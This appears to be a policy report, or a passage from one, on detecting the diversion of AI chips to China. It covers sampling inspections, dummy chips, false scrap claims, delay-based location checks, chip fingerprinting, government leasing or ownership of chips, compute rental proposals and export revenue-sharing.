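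Chips can be missing even when every chip in the sample is accounted for. If 500 of the 100,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would miss all of them about 22 percent of the time. When inspectors do find chips missing from the sample, they can only roughly estimate the total. If 3 of the 300 were missing, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 2,900, and the inspectors would have to check more chips to narrow that range.

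These figures assume that every chip has the same chance of selection. To save on travel, inspectors might instead visit a few sites and check many chips at each. If the 100,000 chips were spread evenly over 100 data centres and all the missing ones came from a single site, inspectors who visited ten sites would have only a 10 percent chance of detecting the loss, even if they counted every chip at those ten.

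### Fake chips and false scrap claims

The arithmetic also works only if inspectors can recognise the right chip. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas allegedly had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

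Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing and the holder has put convincing dummies in place of 900. An inspector who reads only the labels can detect only the other 100 gaps, so a random sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one, compared with 95 percent if there were no dummies. If the holder has replaced all 1,000, the inspector will find no gaps even by reading every label.

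A better identifier would be one that a thief cannot transfer to another object without leaving signs of tampering. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body to coordinate controls on computing power, recommends identifiers that are hard to remove or forge and that software can query. Advanced AI chips already contain a unique secret key. In a check called attestation, an inspector can switch a chip on, send it a random number and check that it returns an answer only that key could have produced. If inspectors did this for half of the 300 chips in the example, their chance of catching the dummies would be at least 78 percent.

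Failed chips create another opportunity for fraud. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a holder with 100,000 chips would scrap about 450 a year. If it reported scrapping 1,450 and sold the extra 1,000 to smugglers, all 1,450 would come off the registry, and sampling the remaining chips could not expose the fraud.

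Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from the Luch plant in much the same way, by staying within its allowance for losses. A standard allowance for chips would be just as risky. The 0.45 percent figure would also be a weak basis for one, because it represents only about five replacements a year at a single site. But a holder can produce a broken chip for inspection, unlike uranium that has gone down a drain. In the example, an inspector who asked to see three of the 1,450 scrapped chips, chosen at random, would have about a 97 percent chance of picking at least one that the holder could not produce. Registries should therefore keep a failed chip on the list until the manufacturer receives it or someone witnesses its destruction.

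Inspectors could also ask for working chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS select serial numbers at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, and BIS could lend replacements. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly, but the CSET researchers concluded that mail-in inspections were not secure enough. A well-organised smuggler might retrieve a requested chip in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. That would be much harder if the smuggler had already sold the server containing it.

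Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but a company could show inspectors a generated or prerecorded scene. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector give unexpected instructions during the call, such as to open a particular rack. CSET found that video inspections also fell short on security.

### Location from signal delay

Remote checks can cover far more chips than a team of inspectors can. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out this approach in 2024.

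A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, asks the chip for attestation and times the round trip. The answer identifies the chip, and the time limits how far away it can be:

**Greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 through optical fibre.

| Round-trip time (milliseconds) | Greatest possible distance (km) | Distance if the whole route is direct fibre (km) |
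|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 30 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 750 | 500 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 750 kilometres of the landmark, and therefore outside China. The chip might still not be in Singapore, since much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia are also within that distance.

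Every millisecond a message waits in network equipment adds 150 kilometres to the greatest possible distance. In an example from the privacy company IVPN, a router on the author's local network took 0.3 milliseconds to reply, so by this calculation it could have been 45 kilometres away. Delays of this size matter mainly for data centres close to a border.

Using several landmarks narrows the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes statistical methods that use past internet delays to estimate the chip's most likely position. These estimates are more precise than the strict limit but easier to fake. A smuggler can slow the replies to make a chip seem farther from a landmark, or use a private high-speed link to make it seem closer. Neither trick can get a distant chip past the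 strict limit, because added delay only increases the apparent distance and no link can carry a signal faster than light.

A stricter limit causes more false alarms, because a chip in its proper location may appear too far away if its route is slow or congested. *AI Compute Governance*, a blog post, identifies frequent false alarms as a potential problem. A landmark can reduce them by sending several messages and using the fastest reply. But if one chip in a thousand wrongly failed a monthly check, a stock of 5 million would produce 5,000 cases a month to investigate.

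A more serious weakness is that the strict limit applies to whatever device holds the key. Someone who extracted the key could leave a decoy in Singapore to answer the landmark and move the real chip to China. A smuggler who took control of a landmark could falsify the times. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key, which would help against the first attack but probably require new hardware.

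### What tests have found

Engineers have already built a rudimentary version of the delay check for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's fleet-management software also estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching the company's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, this is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address. That is usually good enough to identify the country, but often not the city.

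In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this kind of tracking would take two to four years to put in place. By September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald had included it among methods that could be ready in about a year. They estimated that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

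The H100 experiment does not show that all existing chips can report their location securely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against reinstalling old software may not be strong enough, so a holder might be able to remove the location check. Voltgrid News reports that the attestation in Nvidia's tool works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100.

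Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a way to identify chips by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which varies from chip to chip. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many different starting numbers and store the results. A landmark could later pick one of these numbers, have the chip run the program again and compare the new result with the stored one.

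Researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud service and ran a fingerprinting program on them 480 times. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they made no mistakes. The result is promising for so few chips, but a registry would have to distinguish millions, and nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or is moved.

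Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark's measurement of the reply time can establish location only if it is known almost exactly how long the calculation should take. If a smuggler made the program run just 1 percent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and say people should try repeatedly to break the program before anyone relies on it. For now, fingerprints look more useful for exposing dummies during an inspection than for locating chips remotely.

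CSET compared the costs of remote checks and physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). This is strong evidence about relative cost under the assumptions CSET tried, but weaker evidence about how many chips the checks would find in practice, because nobody has run a large system against smugglers trying to beat it. CSET would still send inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

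### Chips sold before the registry began

A random sample can include only chips on the register. If a company bought 10,000 chips before registration began and never declared them, inspectors could check every registered chip in the world without learning that those 10,000 existed. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar failure in Iraq, where IAEA inspectors concentrated on known facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

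Baker, Kulp and colleagues call existing chips a challenge, but think inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many of them retroactively. The obvious place to start would be manufacturers' sales records. Large cloud companies have little reason to hide their chips and could register them quickly. Chips sold through resellers that have closed or lost their records would be harder to trace.

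Production records could at least show how many chips were unaccounted for. If manufacturers had made 10 million chips of a certain type, owners had registered 9 million and recyclers had proof of destroying 200,000, then 800,000 would be unaccounted for. Honest owners who had not registered would be using some of these, and others would be in China or in a landfill. The Department of Energy had trouble with this kind of calculation because its first estimate of American HEU omitted whole periods of production.

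Most of the untracked chips would keep working for years. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, almost 98 percent would still work after five years. By then they would be much less useful than newer chips for training the most advanced models, but people could still run many smaller models on them. It is therefore important to start a registry early, because each year without one adds the latest and most powerful chips to the untracked stock.

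### Objections

An expert interviewed for Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) said that tracking involved "a level of surveillance" that would make many potential buyers uncomfortable. But the delay method can collect very little data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that could work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. Nvidia's present tool collects more, sending data on the chips' location, condition and performance from the customer's machines to Nvidia's cloud service. A registry would also need strict limits on access, because a complete list of data centres and their chips would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services.

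Critics also fear that a tracking feature could become a backdoor into the chip or a way to switch it off. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports delay-based checks, replies that the owner would control the software, which could not alter or stop the chip's work. That is a good answer for a system that only measures delay, but foreign buyers have some reason to worry about what might follow. A version of the Chip Security Act described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* would have had officials study ways to throttle chips.

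Even if landmarks cost $12.5 million a year, that would be only $2.50 a year per chip for a stock of 5 million, a tiny fraction of a chip's price. CSET nevertheless calls the overall expense "feasible but non-trivial". The estimate for landmarks does not include the trained people needed in many countries to follow up alarms, inspect sites and verify scrap.

The effect on sales is the hardest to predict. Villasenor told Marketplace that making it harder for people in China to get good American AI gives them a greater incentive to invest at home. This objection applies to export controls in general, and tracking strengthens it only by making the controls work better. The risk of losing customers elsewhere is more specific to tracking. Faster licensing might offset that risk in countries such as Malaysia, but buyers in most allied countries do not need a licence, so a registry would give them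 more paperwork and no obvious benefit.

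## What government ownership of AI chips would and would not add

Officials could use a registry to learn which AI chips were missing, but companies would still own the chips and could normally sell them. The US government could also keep title to the chips and lease them to companies, as it once did with enriched uranium.

The argument for government ownership of AI chips depends on three claims: that ownership gives a government the right to inspect the chips, take them back and forbid their resale; that officials will use those rights; and that using them will prevent diversion or at least reveal it.

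### What title adds to the law

Owning material is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to have useful rights over it. At Apollo, the AEC could inspect the plant and repossess uranium largely because it had written those powers into licences, leases and contracts. For years, its standard lease did not require a yearly inventory. Today the NRC requires much stricter accounts for uranium that companies own.

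BIS can attach conditions to export licences for chips going abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, pointed out that BIS could have used this power to restrict remote use of chips in foreign data centres, but historically had not. BIS has less power over chips inside the United States, because a sale between two American companies is not an export. Owning those chips would give the government rights over them that it now lacks, though Congress could grant the same rights by law.

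Leased chips would be easier to reclaim than leased uranium, because nobody can blend chips together. But American officials would need help from Malaysian courts or police to recover a server from an uncooperative company in Malaysia. They could not recover one from China without Beijing's consent.

### Whether officials would use their rights

The uranium record suggests that officials do not reliably use the rights they have. The AEC criticised NUMEC's accounts for years but seldom enforced its demands, and the United States compared accounts every year with only five of the foreign partners that held American uranium.

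BIS might do no better as an owner. Tan cites findings by Congress's auditors that BIS is already short of resources to enforce its hardware controls. As a lessor, it would also have to negotiate contracts, collect rent, replace broken chips and take back old ones.

The government's financial interest in the chips would shrink too. A chip that cost $30,000 might be worth a small fraction of that after five years. A lessor concerned about money would stop looking for a missing chip at that point, even though someone in China could still use it.

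### What inspections could reveal

The third claim fits chips better than it fit uranium, because inspectors can identify each missing chip. But they could do that whether a company or the government owned the chips.

Counting leased chips would not reveal misuse by remote users. A lease could require the company to disclose its customers, but an export licence can do the same. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, companies that apply to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China must already list intended remote users in certain countries and describe how the buyer screens its customers.

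### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Title | Custody | Who keeps the accounts | Who bears the cost of a missing chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership with export controls | Company | Company | Each company, for its own purchases and sales | The owner, unless it sold the chip |
| Private ownership with a mandatory registry | Company | Company | Company and registry | The owner, plus any fine |
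| Government title with leases | Government | Company | Company and government | Whoever the lease names |
| Government-run data centres | Government | Government or its contractor | Government or its contractor | Government |

A registry would change who keeps the accounts, while leasing would change who owns the chips. Under leasing, the company would still have custody of the chips and produce most of the records, so managers who wanted to deceive the government would have much the same opportunities as under a registry.

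Government-run data centres would take custody of the chips away from those managers. They would also give officials direct access to customer accounts, which would help them monitor remote use. But employees could still steal chips, as Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from a Russian state plant. The government would also be auditing its own records, and it would have to decide which companies and researchers got computing power.

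Both forms of government ownership would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 5 million chips would cost $150 billion, and the government would have to replace them every few years to keep up with newer chips. The AEC had an easier start in 1946 because it owned nearly all the plants that could make enriched uranium, and almost nobody else had any of the material. Private companies already own most AI chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones. The government would have to buy the existing chips from their owners or leave them outside the system.

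### Ending lawful resale

The best reason for government ownership is that it could end the lawful resale of chips. Today smugglers can hide among honest resellers, and prosecutors have to prove what each seller knew.

If the government owned every advanced chip and its leases banned resale, any company offering one for sale would be breaking its lease. Investigators would not have to show that the seller knew where the chip was going. Legitimate brokers would have no chips to sell, so a smuggler would need a lessee willing to hand over chips it was required to return. A black market could still form, probably more easily than one in enriched uranium, because chips have far more possible users.

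Leasing would also help track old chips, which companies now replace and resell in bulk. Companies would have to return leased chips, and the government could check each chip's key before destroying it or leasing it again.

Congress could get most of these benefits without buying any chips. It could let companies keep ownership but ban resale, or require the registry to approve every sale. Owners would object because they bought the chips expecting to be able to resell them or borrow against them. A resale ban would take less from a lessee, which would have paid only to use the chips. Leasing may therefore be easier to introduce for new chips than a resale ban, if the government can afford to buy them. A private lessor could also ban resale, but it would have more reason than a regulator to overlook a good customer's breaches.

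### What a missing chip should cost

A lease would deter smuggling only if a lessee expected to lose money by selling a chip. Suppose a smuggler will pay $45,000 for a chip, and the lease charges the list price of $30,000 if it goes missing. Ignoring rent and the income the chip could have earned, a lessee who sells it makes $15,000 even if they are certain to be caught, so no inspection rate can deter the sale unless the charge is raised.

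An owner who bought the chip at list price would make the same $15,000. But the owner has already paid the $30,000, while the lessee pays it only if caught. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the lessee's average penalty is $3,000 and its average profit is $42,000. A lease with this penalty would therefore make smuggling more tempting than private ownership does.

To remove the profit, the average penalty has to equal the smuggler's price:

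**Penalty needed = smuggler's price ÷ chance of being caught**

A lessee's chance of being caught selling chips depends on how many it sells. Suppose it holds 100,000 chips and inspectors check 300 at random. If they find even one missing, they count the rest and charge the lessee for every chip they cannot find.

| Chips sold to smugglers | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Penalty needed per chip |
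|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | $47,000 |
| 100 | 26% | $173,000 |
| 10 | 3% | $1.5 million |

More inspections would allow a lower penalty. With about 2,950 checks, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 100 chips were missing, and the penalty needed would fall from $173,000 to about $47,000. If the smuggler's price doubled, every penalty in the table would have to double.

When a lease ends, the company has to return every chip, which gives the government one more chance to check for theft. If it tests the returned chips properly, it will find almost any theft. But the company will have had the smuggler's money in the meantime. At 8 percent interest, $45,000 grows to about $61,000 in four years, so a penalty due at the end of the lease would have to be at least that high. NUMEC may have gained from a similar delay.

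A penalty also works only if the company can pay it. A shell company could lease chips, sell them and go bankrupt. The government could demand a deposit larger than the chips' black-market price, but honest companies would then have to tie up more money than the chips cost to buy.

American courts often refuse to enforce a contract penalty far above the likely damage, so Congress would probably have to put the largest penalties into law. It could then apply them to chips that companies own as well.

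### Proposals to rent out computing power

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposed keeping the chips under American ownership without transferring them to the government. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would own the chips and sell Chinese customers access over the internet. They could cut off a customer at any time and monitor for links to the Chinese military. Renewals would also give them more chances to negotiate than sales would, because buyers replace their chips only every three or four years. American companies would earn money both from selling the chips to cloud providers and from renting them out.

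The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave another reason to doubt that selling chips creates lasting control. A buyer pays for a chip once and can then run any code on it, whereas an electricity company controls the supply for as long as it has customers.

Critics of renting reply that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip and then let the same customer use it remotely. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Some critics also fear that Chinese developers could use rented chips to catch up with American developers. Customers are hard to screen because they can hide behind shell companies or spread their work across several data centres, and because cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

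Tan also gives reasons to keep renting. American intelligence agencies may learn from Chinese companies' use of American data centres, and China could retaliate against a ban by restricting rare earths. Strict rules might also lead data centres in other countries to use Chinese chips, although China has few to export for now.

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 would require a licence for a deal the size of Tencent's. It controls exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it probably does not cover rentals from data centres inside the United States. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate those rentals too, but the bill was not yet law when Tan wrote in May.

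Under RAND's plan, an American cloud company keeps the chips, and the government does not need to own them. The company can cut off access without asking a foreign court, which a government could not do if it leased out a server in a foreign company's building. The plan's weakness is that the company has to find out who the customer is and be willing to lose the business.

### Proposals for public ownership

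Most public-ownership plans under discussion in 2026 concern shares in companies, not title to chips. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to put half the equity of the top AI companies into a public fund that would pay Americans, according to Quartz. The government would also get board seats and votes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested "universal basic compute", in which each citizen would receive an allowance of AI use to spend, sell or donate.

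American Action Forum reports that the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies and opened talks with OpenAI about another stake. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026.

Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI laboratories. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that both Sanders's plan and Trump's could turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control". The R Street Institute warned that companies under central control would put their effort into pleasing politicians.

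Plans for government ownership mainly address who should profit from AI and who should control the companies. If the government held half the votes on a company's board, it could order that company to count its chips, but a regulator with the right powers could order every company to do so.

### Government revenue from chips sold to China

The US government already takes a share of the revenue from some chip exports. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain less powerful chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 there for a 25 percent share. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on December 1, 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50 percent (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

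The government collects the 25 percent as an import tariff. BIS requires a laboratory in the United States to test H200s before they go to China, so Nvidia must first import them from Taiwan. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that chips for American data centres are exempt, and that the importer gets no refund when it sends the others abroad. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) therefore describes the arrangement as effectively an export fee.

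The tariff's legality is uncertain. Export law forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government can answer that the tariff is a tax on imports, and that a chip made in the United States would escape it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that chip companies may not want to challenge the tariff, because they could lose their licences if they won.

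So far the money has been small. BIS had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese buyers by November 2026, but its head told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Chinese officials had also restricted imports. H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

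The tariff could raise much more. If each H200 had an import value of $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500 per chip, or about $4.4 billion for all 580,000. That is nearly ten times the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in 2027.

Like the AEC, the present government has conflicting roles. It earns money when a licence for China leads to a sale, which gives officials a reason to approve licences. But it collects no tariff on smuggled chips, so the same officials also have a financial reason to catch smugglers.

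The licensing record is consistent with this conflict but does not prove it. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, so officials might have approved them without the tariff. The government also tightened its controls on remote use in November, through a rule that BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

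Owning shares in Nvidia would give the government a worse conflict of interest, because it would benefit from every chip Nvidia sold, including any sold to a smuggler's front company. Trump has said he has thought about taking a stake. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes how the government acquired 9.9 percent of Intel. According to Intel's board papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The Commerce Department also includes BIS, which decides on Nvidia's export licences.

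A government that leased out chips would earn rent from each company it supplied, and would lose that rent if it cut the company off. If chips went missing, it would also have to admit to Congress that they were its own property. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the accounts and inspections to an agency that neither received the rent nor chose the lessees.
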